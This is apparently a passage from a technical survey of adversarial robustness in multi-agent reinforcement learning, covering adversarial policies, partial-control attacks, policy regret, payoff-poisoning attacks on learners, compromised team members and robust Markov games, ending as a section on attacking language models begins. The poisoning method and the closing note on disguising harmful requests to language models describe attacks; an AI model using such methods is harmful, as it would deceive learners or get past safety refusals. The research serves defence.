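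Another part of the proof is doubtful. The paper derives an inequality for one small training step and then applies it to the whole distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. This would be valid if the reward were concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's, but the paper says the theorem covers games without this property.

The experiments are more persuasive as a comparison with self-play. The researchers used two kinds of trained adversary to attack policies in six games, including StarCraft II and the four from Gleave and colleagues' work. On average, adversaries beat self-play policies more often than the policies' own training partners did, but no adversary managed this against PATROL policies. PATROL's advantage was unclear in four-legged sumo, where attacks rarely work. In the two games the researchers timed, PATROL took about 1.7 times as long to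 train as self-play.

These results are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm it. Each adversary in the robot games trained for 30 million steps, and one of the Go adversaries made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it found a winning strategy. Guo and colleagues also say that the guarantee doesn't extend to turn-based games such as Go and poker.

### Attackers with partial control

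An attacker who hijacks a drone may control only some of its actions. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model this with an attack budget $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. At every step, the other agent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy $\hat\pi$ otherwise:

$$\pi=(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi+\epsilon\,\tilde\pi.$$

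Full control, as in Gleave and colleagues' attack, corresponds to $\epsilon=1$. A smaller budget makes an attack harder to notice. In simulated sumo, an attack with $\epsilon=0.2$ changed the positions the victim observed much less than a full-control attack with the same win rate did.

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the attack can reduce the victim's total reward by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, it allows a loss of 4,000, although the total can never exceed 100. At this $\gamma$, the bound is useful only when the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

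Liu and colleagues defend the victim by having the two sides learn at different speeds. In the simplest version, the attacker finds a complete best response, the victim takes one small step against it, and the process repeats. The same order stabilised the linear-quadratic controller. In rock-paper-scissors it brought the victim's exploitability close to zero, while taking equal steps or exchanging full best responses did not. Finding a full best response every time takes a lot of computation, so in a second version both sides take steps, but the attacker's are much larger.

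For both versions, they proved that after enough rounds $T$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{exploitability}(\pi_t)\ \le\ \delta,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the victim's policy in round $t$ and $\delta$ is any error the designer chooses. The guarantee is for the average over training, so the method picks one of these policies at random instead of taking the last. At most half of them can have an exploitability above $2\delta$. In the version where both sides take steps, the victim's step size must shrink in proportion to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's in proportion to $\delta^4$. Halving the error therefore means making the victim's steps 256 times smaller and the attacker's 16 times smaller.

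Unlike PATROL's proof, this one doesn't assume that a small pool contains the best response. But it requires each policy to be a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. Such a table is feasible for Kuhn poker but not for a robot with continuous movements, and the experiments used neural networks for both. Important states also must not be too rare among the starting positions, or the victim might learn too little about them. The designer must know the other agent's normal policy and choose a budget.

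In Kuhn poker, an exact search of the game could find the attacker's best response, and training against that response gave the lowest exploitability. In sumo between many-legged robots, a newly trained attacker scored lower against the two-speed defence than against defences trained by self-play or at equal speeds. The table shows the attacker's score, counting a draw as half a win, when the actual budget differs from the one assumed in training.

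| Budget assumed by the defence | Actual budget 0.3 | Actual budget 0.7 | Actual budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The wrestlers had identical bodies, so an attacker with full control could score 0.5 even against a perfect defence. The 0.50 in the bottom row is therefore as good as possible if the attacker was close to a best response. But the attacker trained for only 20 million steps, compared with 30 million for the defence, and might have scored higher with more training. Preparing for too weak an attacker raised the attacker's score more than preparing for too strong an attacker. An attacker with full control scored 0.21 more against a defence trained for a budget of 0.3 than against one trained for full control. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 scored only 0.06 more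 against the full-control defence than against the one trained for its own budget.

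## An opponent that reacts to the learner's past play

Most of the attackers in the Go and robot experiments trained against a frozen policy. If the defender keeps learning, its choices also shape the opponent's later behaviour. For instance, a company that pays one ransom demand may receive more demands than one that refuses. The defender then has to judge each policy by the responses it would provoke. External regret doesn't account for these responses, because it holds the opponent's moves fixed.

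### Counting the opponent's reaction

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player earns 0.6 a round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect.

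Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner who always cooperates earns 0.6 a round but has large external regret, because defecting would have earned more against those same cooperative moves. But if the learner had defected throughout, the opponent would have defected from the second round on, and the learner would have earned about 0.2 a round. To keep external regret low, the learner has to defect almost always, and so earns only about 0.2 a round.

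Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that external regret compares the learner with an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of moves while the learner secretly plays another. Their alternative, policy regret, asks what the learner would have earned by using one fixed policy from the start. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, define it for a Markov game played over $T$ episodes as

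$$\mathrm{PR}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V\big(\pi,\,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)-V\big(\pi^t,\,f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^t$ is the learner's policy in episode $t$, and $V$ is the learner's expected reward for one episode. The function $f_t$ takes the learner's policies up to and including episode $t$ and returns the opponent's policy for that episode. External regret uses the same opponent policy, $f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)$, to compute both the learner's reward and the reward of the policy it is compared with. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that always defects has a policy regret of about 0.4 per round compared with always cooperating.

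*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that against some opponents, any play with low external regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. It also proved that this conflict disappears if both players use low-external-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that the last few moves hardly affect the next strategy. But a stable opponent barely reacts to recent play, so this result doesn't cover tit-for-tat.

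A learner can also have low external regret while losing steadily. Suppose a robot uses Exp3 to choose among ten controllers and sees only the result of the one it used. An opponent who knows the rule can compute Exp3's current probabilities and set each controller's loss equal to its probability. Exp3 then moves away from whichever controllers it favours until all ten have a probability of about 0.1, and the robot loses about 0.1 on every run. External regret is low because every other controller would have lost the same amount on those runs. But a robot that always used one controller would have lost almost nothing, because the opponent's simulation of Exp3 would have lowered that controller's probability and therefore its loss.

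### An opponent that remembers the first policy

Nguyen-Tang and Arora use an even simpler opponent to prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in general. This opponent reacts only to the learner's policy in the first episode.

Suppose the learner has three policies, A, B and C, and is equally likely to start with each. The opponent plays so that every policy earns 0 in every episode if the learner starts with A, and 1 in every episode if it starts with B or C. After 1,000 episodes, a learner that started with A has earned nothing. Its external regret is zero, because no other policy would have earned anything against the opponent's actual play. But using B from the start would have earned 1,000, so its policy regret is 1,000. The learner starts with A a third of the time, so its expected policy regret is about 333.

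In general, if the learner's most likely first policy has probability $p$, an opponent that punishes that policy causes expected policy regret proportional to $pT$. The learner has no information before the first episode and can't undo the choice later, so a cleverer algorithm doesn't help.

### When learning becomes possible again

The first condition is limited memory: the opponent's response depends only on the learner's last $m$ policies, so the effect of a mistake wears off. For games in which the learner just picks one of a few actions each round, this is enough. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take any algorithm with low external regret and make it hold each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, then show it only the batch's average loss. Earlier actions can distort only the first $m$ rounds of a batch. If the original algorithm's regret after $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret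 is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

With ten controllers, a million runs and an opponent that remembers the last five runs, Exp3 with batches of 130 has an average policy regret of at most 0.12 per run. Against disturbances that don't react, the bound for ordinary Exp3 is about 0.007, so even a short memory makes the guarantee much weaker.

The memory limit must apply to everything the opponent can use to recall the learner's behaviour, including the opponent's own past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an opponent might defect whenever either player defected in the previous round. This opponent remembers only one round, but a single defection by the learner makes it defect forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues show that players can carry information forward through their actions in this way, and that this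 can make low regret impossible. They therefore require the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially.

Markov games need more than limited memory. Even an opponent with no memory can make learning impractical by secretly drawing one of $L$ policies before each episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that the regret can then be at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{T\,(SA/L)^L},$$

where the learner has $A$ actions and the game has $S(A+1)$ states. With 60 states, two actions and 20 opposing policies, the factor $(SA/L)^L$ is about a million. Reducing the average regret to 0.1 an episode would take on the order of 100 million episodes.

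They therefore add a second condition, that the opponent is stationary, meaning it always responds the same way to the same recent policies. This still isn't enough. In their example, the opponent allows a reward only if the learner plays one particular policy, and every other policy earns zero and gives no information about which one that is. A game with ten steps, ten states and two actions has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{30}$, and the learner may have to try nearly all of them. Seeing the opponent's policy after each episode doesn't help, because it doesn't show how the opponent would respond to an untried policy.

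The third condition, consistency, means that if two of the learner's policies do the same thing in a given state at a given step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. The learner can therefore generalise across policies, with one response to learn for each combination of step, state and action, or 200 in this example. Under all three conditions, Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithms have policy regret of the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average regret. If the opponent remembers more than one policy, the learner has to change policy rarely and discard the first $m-1$ episodes after each change.

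They argue that a self-interested opponent has good reason to be consistent, but this doesn't hold for an opponent who plans ahead. Suppose a thief chooses a corridor, and the guard later blocks one of two exits. If the guard's policy changes from blocking the east exit to blocking the west, a thief who knows the policy will choose a different corridor at the start, even though the guard's first move is the same.

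*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with smoothness, which requires that small changes in the learner's expected action cause only small changes in the opponent's response. The learner does not need to see the state or the opponent's moves, but its observations over a short window must reveal enough about both. Policy regret is again of order $\sqrt{T}$, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Smoothness also excludes some natural opponents, such as a best-responding thief in the two-door game, who switches abruptly from the first door to the second as the guard's probability of watching the first door passes 3/4.

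Arora's algorithm keeps each policy for a period that can be up to twice as long as the previous one. It chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that fits the data so far, and ends the period early if that model stops fitting the data. Without this check, one bad choice could last for a fixed share of all episodes. The method also works if the opponent's memory fades gradually. If each past policy's influence shrinks by 10% an episode and the game lasts 10,000 episodes, the learner discards about 100 episodes after each change of policy. These results concern how much data a learner needs, but finding the best policy may take an impractical amount of computation.

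### What an equilibrium strategy gives up

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds whatever the opponent remembers and however consistently it plays. The guard's three-in-four strategy still limits the expected loss to 0.75 a night, however the thief uses the past.

But suppose the thief always avoids the door where the guard stood the night before. The equilibrium guard still loses 0.75 a night on average, while a guard who switches doors every night catches the thief every time after the first night. The equilibrium guard has no external regret on average, and no policy regret compared with any fixed probabilities. It has regret only when the comparison includes policies that depend on where the guard stood the night before. Switching every night is risky, though, because a thief who notices the pattern can avoid the guard every time.

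Policy regret includes equilibrium learning as a special case. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider an opponent who always chooses the most damaging response to the learner's current policy. The best fixed policy then achieves the value of the game, so a learner that matches it plays as well as an equilibrium strategy. If the opponent instead maximises its own reward, the benchmark is the best result the learner could get by committing first, as in Stackelberg play.

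Many researchers compare the learner only with the value of the game because stronger benchmarks can require too much data. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves that the number of episodes needed to compete with the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives efficient algorithms for this goal when the opponent reveals its policy after each episode and at least one side has few policies to consider. If the opponent doesn't reveal its policy, the problem is hard even when both sides have few policies.

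*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts to how much the opponent changes, for a learner who never sees the opponent's actions. After $K$ episodes, the learner's shortfall from the value of the game is at most of the order of $K^{2/3}$. If the opponent keeps to a fixed policy, the learner's shortfall from the best response to that policy is of the order of $\sqrt{K}$. Both guarantees concern external regret or the value of the game, so they don't measure what the learner could gain by changing the opponent's behaviour.

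### False reward readings

An attacker can also influence a learner without playing the game, by falsifying the payoffs that the learner observes. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, study strongly monotone games, in which players choose from continuous ranges and their payoffs curve so that there is exactly one equilibrium. Several algorithms provably converge to this equilibrium when each player sees only its own payoff after each round, but Yao and colleagues proved that an attacker can mislead all of them by altering the payoffs that one player sees.

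Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each earns 9 − 0.05 × (total sales) on every unit it sells. A firm's best response is to sell 90 units minus half of what the other sells, so in equilibrium each sells 60 units and earns 180. An attacker shows the first firm a false payoff curve that lowers its best response by 15 units. The firms then settle at 40 and 70 units, where the first earns 140 and the second earns 245.

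The attacker raises or lowers the false curve so that it crosses the true one at the false best response. When the first firm sells 40 units, it sees its true payoff of 140. If it tries 41, it actually earns 141.45, but the attacker shows it 139.95, so it goes back to 40. The attacker has to lie only when the firm tries another quantity, and its departures from 40 become rarer and smaller as the algorithm converges.

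If $c_t$ is the change to the observed payoff in round $t$, the attack needs an expected total budget of at most

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}|c_t|\Big]\le C_0\,T^{\,1-\frac{p\alpha}{p+1}}.$$

The constant $C_0$ depends on the game and the algorithm. The numbers $\alpha$ and $p$ describe how fast the algorithm converges. Its distance from equilibrium, raised to the power $p$, shrinks on average at least as fast as $t^{-p\alpha}$. For the fastest known algorithm, $\alpha=1/4$ and $p=2$, so a budget of order $T^{5/6}$ is enough.

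Yao and colleagues call such a budget imperceptible because the average change per round tends to zero, but it does so very slowly. Ignoring the constant, the budget for a million rounds is 100,000, an average of 0.1 per round on payoffs between 0 and 1. Reducing that average to 0.01 would take a million times as many rounds. The attacker must also know the victim's payoff function and see the other players' choices. In a market with many firms, the guaranteed shift in the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to the number of firms.

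Slower learning gives some protection. The fastest algorithm still converges to the true equilibrium if the total corruption grows more slowly than $T^{3/4}$. Reducing its learning rate more quickly over time can raise this limit to $T^{0.95}$. But after a million rounds without an attack, the bound on the squared error would have fallen only about fourfold instead of a thousandfold, again ignoring constants. For the fastest algorithm, Yao and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed with total corruption between $T^{3/4}$ and $T^{5/6}$.

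Learning in two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of actions can be more robust. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, let the players deviate from the prescribed algorithm. If the sizes of the deviations add up to $C$ over $T$ rounds, the players' average strategies are within roughly $C/T$ of equilibrium, so they still approach equilibrium if $C$ grows more slowly than $T$. A player's regret grows in proportion to its own total deviation but only with the square root of its opponent's.

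The players in that work see the expected payoff of every action after each round, whereas Yao and colleagues' victim sees only the payoff of the action it took. This probably explains much of the difference. A false curve can match the true one at the chosen action while misrepresenting all the others. But a player who sees every payoff would receive false numbers in every round, so the attacker's total budget would grow in proportion to $T$.

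## Teams and many-player games with a compromised member

With a third player, an equilibrium strategy no longer limits the average loss of the player who uses it, because a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Two players against one

Ana, Ben and Cal each show heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. In one equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. Each player then loses 2 with probability 1/4 and gains 1 with probability 1/2, for an average of zero.

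Suppose Ben and Cal agree to show heads every time. Ana's coin lands on tails half the time, so she loses 1 a round on average. She could avoid this loss by always showing heads, but that stops working if Ben and Cal secretly toss one coin each round and both show the result. Ana then loses 1 a round on average whatever she does.

All three players showing heads every time is also an equilibrium, since anyone who switches alone loses 2. If everybody follows it, it gives the same payoff as the fair coins, but it is riskier because Ana loses 2 every round if Ben and Cal both switch to tails.

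### A team that cannot share a coin

Suppose two guards protect the doors with prizes of 3 and 1, and it takes both guards to catch the thief. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) studies teams like this, whose members share an objective but cannot coordinate their actions, perhaps because communication is forbidden or impractical.

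If the guards could randomise together in secret, they would stand together at the first door three nights in four and at the second door otherwise, losing 0.75 on average. If each has to randomise separately, they sometimes end up at different doors and catch nobody. Their best strategy is for each to choose the first door with probability 0.82, which limits the average loss to 0.97. This is only slightly better than standing together at the first door every night, which loses 1.

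The order of commitment matters again, even though everyone may randomise. A thief who commits first can guarantee only 0.75, because guards who know how likely he is to choose each door can both go to the better one. The minimax theorem doesn't apply because a mixture of two pairs of independent strategies is usually correlated, so the guards can't play it.

The equilibria of this game also have very different results. If both guards always stand at the second door and the thief always takes the 3 behind the first, neither guard can reduce the loss by moving alone. If the prize behind the first door were 1,000 instead, the team would lose 1,000 a night in this equilibrium, but both guards standing at that door would limit the loss to 1. Maddila and colleagues note that the team's best equilibrium can have an arbitrarily higher payoff than any other, but computing it, even approximately,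 is intractable in large games.

Finding some equilibrium is easier. In one algorithm, every adversary repeatedly plays a best response while every team member takes a small step to reduce the team's loss. A linear program then looks for adversary strategies that complete an equilibrium. The algorithm works with several independent adversaries, such as poachers in the same park. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. But the algorithm may return a bad equilibrium. If both guards start at the second door, it stops immediately, because a small step by either guard does not reduce the team's loss.

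### Corruption of up to k members

*Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can take full control of any group of up to $k$ of a team's $n$ agents after training. With ten agents and $k=2$, there are 56 possible groups, including the empty one. The paper proposes an adversarially robust Nash equilibrium, in which the agents' policies already account for corrupted agents.

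Nika and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists in general-sum Markov games, where the players' rewards need not add up to zero. One of their algorithms uses a model of the game and provably converges under standard assumptions. In the more practical one, Adversarially Robust Training, each agent learns independently, taking gradient steps to raise its reward while the attacker tries to lower it. This training made agents more resilient in cooperative games and in games that mix cooperation with competition.

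The number of corrupted players changes which strategy is safest. If two of the three coin players may be corrupted, Ana should toss a fair coin, which limits her average loss to 1, whereas always showing heads could lose her 2. Even at a robust equilibrium, the remaining loss can be large. If one guard is corrupted and avoids the thief's door, the thief takes 3 every night, and the honest guard cannot prevent it.

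Preparing for constant failures can also make a team too cautious. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2026) therefore adds a "Switcher" that learns during training when a malfunction would do the most harm and which agent should have it. The rest of the team learns to recover from these failures.

### Attackers with unknown aims

A compromised robot may have its own goals or be broken. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) argue that a team prepared only for the worst saboteur may respond badly to anything milder. They model the problem as a Bayesian game, in which each agent has a hidden type that determines its aims, and the other agents hold beliefs about that type. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and agents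 update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever possible.

There are infinitely many possible aims, so Kazari and Dán group attackers by the damage they do to a reference team trained without attacks. The severity of an attacking policy $\rho$ is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V(\rho)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

where $V(\rho)$ is the reference team's expected reward under attack, $V_{\max}$ is its reward without one, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the compromised member could cause. If these are 60, 100 and 20, the severity is 0.5. With four levels of equal width, this attacker belongs to level 2.

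Their method, BATPAL, trains the team like this:

1. Train one attacker for each severity level. It minimises the current team's reward, but the damage it would do to the reference team must stay within its level.
2. Train a network to estimate, from what an agent has observed, whether a teammate is compromised, which one, and how severely.
3. Update the team's policies, which receive this estimate as an input, and return to step 1.

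The levels are meant to reduce how much reward the team gives up by preparing for the worst attacker. If the team knew the compromised member and the severity level $k$ out of $K$, a policy prepared for the worst attacker in that level would earn at most $k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$ less than the best response to the actual attacker. In the example, this bound is 40 for level 2, compared with 80 for a team that prepares for all attackers at once. The bound assumes that agents can observe the full state and know the level, but BATPAL has to estimate the level.

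The researchers tested the teams against three attackers they had not trained against. One only minimised the team's reward, while the other two also tried to behave normally. The table shows the share of battles won by a team of five units in StarCraft II. EIR-MAPPO is an earlier method that estimates who is compromised but prepares only for the worst case. The last column is an exception, showing a team that trained against the attacker in question and knew which one it faced.

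| Attacker | Ordinary training | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimises reward | 0% | 35% | 72% | 75% |
| Partly disguised | 10% | 27% | 52% | 83% |
| More disguised | 38% | 56% | 71% | 90% |

With ten units, BATPAL won between 82% and 92% of battles against these three attackers, compared with 42% to 47% for ordinary training. The other two tasks were collecting food and spreading out to cover landmarks, both scored from 0 to 1. On food, BATPAL scored 0.35 to 0.59, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for ordinary training. On landmarks, it scored 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.53 to 0.63. Over the four tasks, BATPAL outperformed every rival method in 11 of the 12 comparisons involving unfamiliar attackers.

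Kazari and Dán describe this as almost no regret, which fits some of the results but not the 31-point gap for the partly disguised attacker. They also write that BATPAL almost always beats rival methods on the attacks those methods were trained against, but it did so in only 7 of 12 cases. Every team faced the same set of attacking policies, so the scores don't show how BATPAL would do against an attacker retrained against the finished team.

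Removing the belief estimate cut the win rate against the reward-minimising attacker from 72% to 33%. Giving the team the true severity level and the identity of the compromised member also lowered it, to 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the severity level doesn't identify the actual attack, so a team that relies fully on it may respond to the wrong one.

### A compromised member who behaves well

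BATPAL learns in a simulator against attackers created by its designers. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) instead consider a team that must learn while some members are already compromised. A central planner announces an action for each member, but compromised members may secretly take a different one. The planner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but never who disobeyed or what they did. Unlike Kazari and Dán, Sun and Wang assume no prior probabilities for the attacker's type.

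Randomising can be essential when the compromised members have to act without seeing the plan. If these members see the plan before they act, the team can do just as well without randomising, because the result of the random draw is no longer secret.

Sun and Wang measure security regret, which compares the reward that each policy guarantees against the worst sabotage with the best possible guarantee $v^*$. If $W(\pi_k)$ is the guarantee of the policy used in episode $k$, and $m_k$ is its expected reward against what the attacker actually does, then

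$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[v^*-W(\pi_k)\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[v^*-m_k\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[m_k-W(\pi_k)\big].$$

The last sum, called the response gap, is zero if the attacker always does as much damage as it can. An attacker who holds back makes it large, and the planner cannot detect this.

Suppose two plans each earn 0.5 if everyone obeys. Sabotage can reduce one plan's reward to zero but has no effect on the other, and the planner doesn't know which plan is vulnerable. If the compromised member always obeys, the planner sees 0.5 every time and can't learn which plan is safe. Over 1,000 episodes, the expected security regret is at least 250 in one of the two possible cases, even though the team never loses any reward. Sun and Wang prove with a similar pair of games that no algorithm can avoid this.

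Their own algorithm keeps the first sum on the right-hand side below the order of $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint plans. The response gap is added to this sum. Ten members with three actions each have 59,049 joint plans, so $\sqrt{A}$ is 243. The proof also assumes a routine that approximately solves a difficult optimisation problem before each episode.

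### Minimax regret instead of a prior

Relying on probabilities for hidden types is risky if the opponent can influence them. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a version of capture the flag in which the Blue team searches for a flag and only the Red team knows where it is. If Blue thinks the flag is probably on the right, Red has a reason to put it on the left.

Suppose Blue has three plans, with these chances of success against Red's best defence:

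| Blue's plan | Flag on the right | Flag on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Rush right | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rush left | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hold back, then choose | 0.70 | 0.25 |

If Blue trusts a 60% chance that the flag is on the right, rushing right is best, with an average result of 0.58. If Blue maximises its worst result, it rushes left, where the result never falls below 0.30. The regret of a plan is how much worse it does than the best plan for the flag's true location. The largest regret is 0.30 for rushing right, 0.60 for rushing left and 0.20 for holding back. A Blue team that minimises its largest regret therefore holds back, and stays within 0.20 of a fully informed team wherever the flag is.

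In a minimax-regret equilibrium, Blue minimises its largest regret while Red plays a best response for each flag location. Aggarwal and How's refinement excludes locations that were initially very unlikely and lets the probabilities of the others change in any way. This makes Blue less cautious, but the guarantee fails if Red can use one of the excluded locations. Aggarwal and How compute strategies with a version of double oracle that solves each small game approximately. On graph-shaped maps, these strategies did substantially better in the worst case than Bayesian equilibrium strategies.

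### Uncertain dynamics for every player

In a robust Markov game, the players are unsure how their actions change the state, as well as what the others will do. Each player judges a joint policy by the player's own worst case over a set of possible dynamics, in the same way as the single robot whose opponent chose the laws of motion. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses sets based on total-variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. If $p$ is the expected distribution of the next state, $u$ the value of each state and $\rho$ the allowed distance, the worst case is

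$$T_\rho(p,u)=\min_{q:\ \mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\ \sum_s q(s)\,u(s).$$

When other players randomise, it matters whether one averages before or after taking this minimum. Wang gives an example with two states, worth 0 and 1, and $\rho=1/2$. A teammate's coin decides which state comes next:

- If the coin leads to the state worth 0, nature can't make things worse, so the worst case is 0.
- If it leads to the state worth 1, nature can move half the probability to the other state, so the worst case is 1/2.

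The average of these two worst cases is 1/4. But averaging first gives each state probability 1/2, and nature can then move all the probability from the good state to the bad one, so the worst case of the average is 0. The results differ because, in the first calculation, nature's allowance has no effect when the coin already leads to the bad state.

This makes learning harder because ordinary methods learn from one observed next state at a time, and a single observation makes the outcome look certain. If both states are equally likely, applying the formula to single observations gives 1/4 on average, although the true worst case is 0. Wang's algorithm instead draws a batch of next states for the same joint action. For values between 0 and 1 and a batch of $n$, the average error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.05 for a batch of 100.

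A robust Nash equilibrium can be hard to compute even with two players and zero-sum rewards. Suppose a move transfers one chip, but neither player knows in which direction. Each player must plan for losing the chip, so both prefer a move that transfers nothing. Their interests now partly coincide, and the methods for zero-sum games no longer apply. Wang cites a proof that the problem is PPAD-hard when the rewards are uncertain. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large class of fixed-point problems that have no known fast algorithm.

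Some kinds of uncertainty avoid this difficulty. In *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024), nature takes over with a fixed probability at each step and can choose any next state. This reduces each player's return by the same amount whatever action anyone takes. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' worst-case values therefore still add up to a constant, so Jiao and Li's algorithm can learn a robust Nash equilibrium.

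### Coarse correlated equilibrium

For more players, most of this research settles for a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a known distribution $\mu$ and tells each player their part. Before hearing the recommendation, no player $i$ can gain by deciding to ignore it and play some fixed action $b$ instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(a)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})\big].$$

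Here $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-i}$ are the other players' actions. The robust version uses the player's worst-case payoff. The players don't need an actual mediator, because if every player's average external regret goes to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of these equilibria.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player may still gain by deviating after hearing the recommendation. Suppose a mediator tells two players to play A, B or C together, with equal probability. Matching on A or B earns each player 1, playing A against C earns the A player 0.5, and all other payoffs are zero. Obeying earns 2/3 on average, while always playing A, the best fixed action, earns 1/2, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "C" would do better to play A, earning 0.5 instead of 0. The stricter concept of correlated equilibrium also rules out such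 gains.

With three or more players, correlated moves can hurt one of them. When Ben and Cal secretly share a coin and Ana tosses her own, none of the three can gain by changing alone, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and Ana loses 1 a round in it. Even if every player has low regret, then, Ana may get less than the zero she would get in the Nash equilibrium with three separate coins. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's part of a coarse correlated equilibrium is an equilibrium strategy by itself.

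### How much data the players need

The number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game can grow exponentially with the number of players, even when the dynamics are certain. Learning coarse correlated equilibria avoids this growth in ordinary Markov games, but for years learning the robust versions did not. An earlier method, DR-NVI, samples every joint action in every state, and ten players with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions.

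In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) avoided this growth by changing the uncertainty set. Each player averages over what the others might do before taking the worst case, so the coin example gives 0. Shi and colleagues argue that people who are uncertain about others often reason this way. Wang's algorithm keeps the original set, which gives 1/4 in the same example.

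The table compares upper bounds on the number of samples per state needed to learn a robust coarse correlated equilibrium. The figures are for ten steps, five actions per player, an uncertainty level of 1/2 and an error of 0.1 on a total reward of up to 10, and they omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Grows with | 10 players | 20 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | Product of the action counts | $2\times10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{19}$ |
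| Shi and colleagues | Sum of the action counts | $10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{12}$ |
| Wang | Largest action count | $8\times10^{10}$ | $8\times10^{10}$ |
| Jiao and Li | Sum of the action counts | $10^{7}$ | $2\times10^{7}$ |

Only DR-NVI and Wang's algorithm solve the same problem. At these settings, Wang's bound is smaller for nine or more players. Jiao and Li's method needs far fewer samples because it handles a simpler kind of uncertainty. They prove that no method for this kind of uncertainty can improve on their bound by more than a factor of about the number of players.

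All four methods assume a simulator that can show the result of any joint action in any state. They also treat each state separately, so the number of samples needed grows with the number of states, which may be infinite for a robot. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) replace the states with $d$ numerical features per player and assume that the expected dynamics are linear in them. Their bound is of order $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$, which is about $10^{18}$ samples with 50 features and the same settings as before.

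## Language models trained against an attacking model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. Attackers then disguise the request until the model answers it. They can send any text, whereas defences for image models deal with a fixed set of small changes to the image. Poker and Go have simple rules for who has won, but here a second language model usually has to judge whether the answer was harmful.

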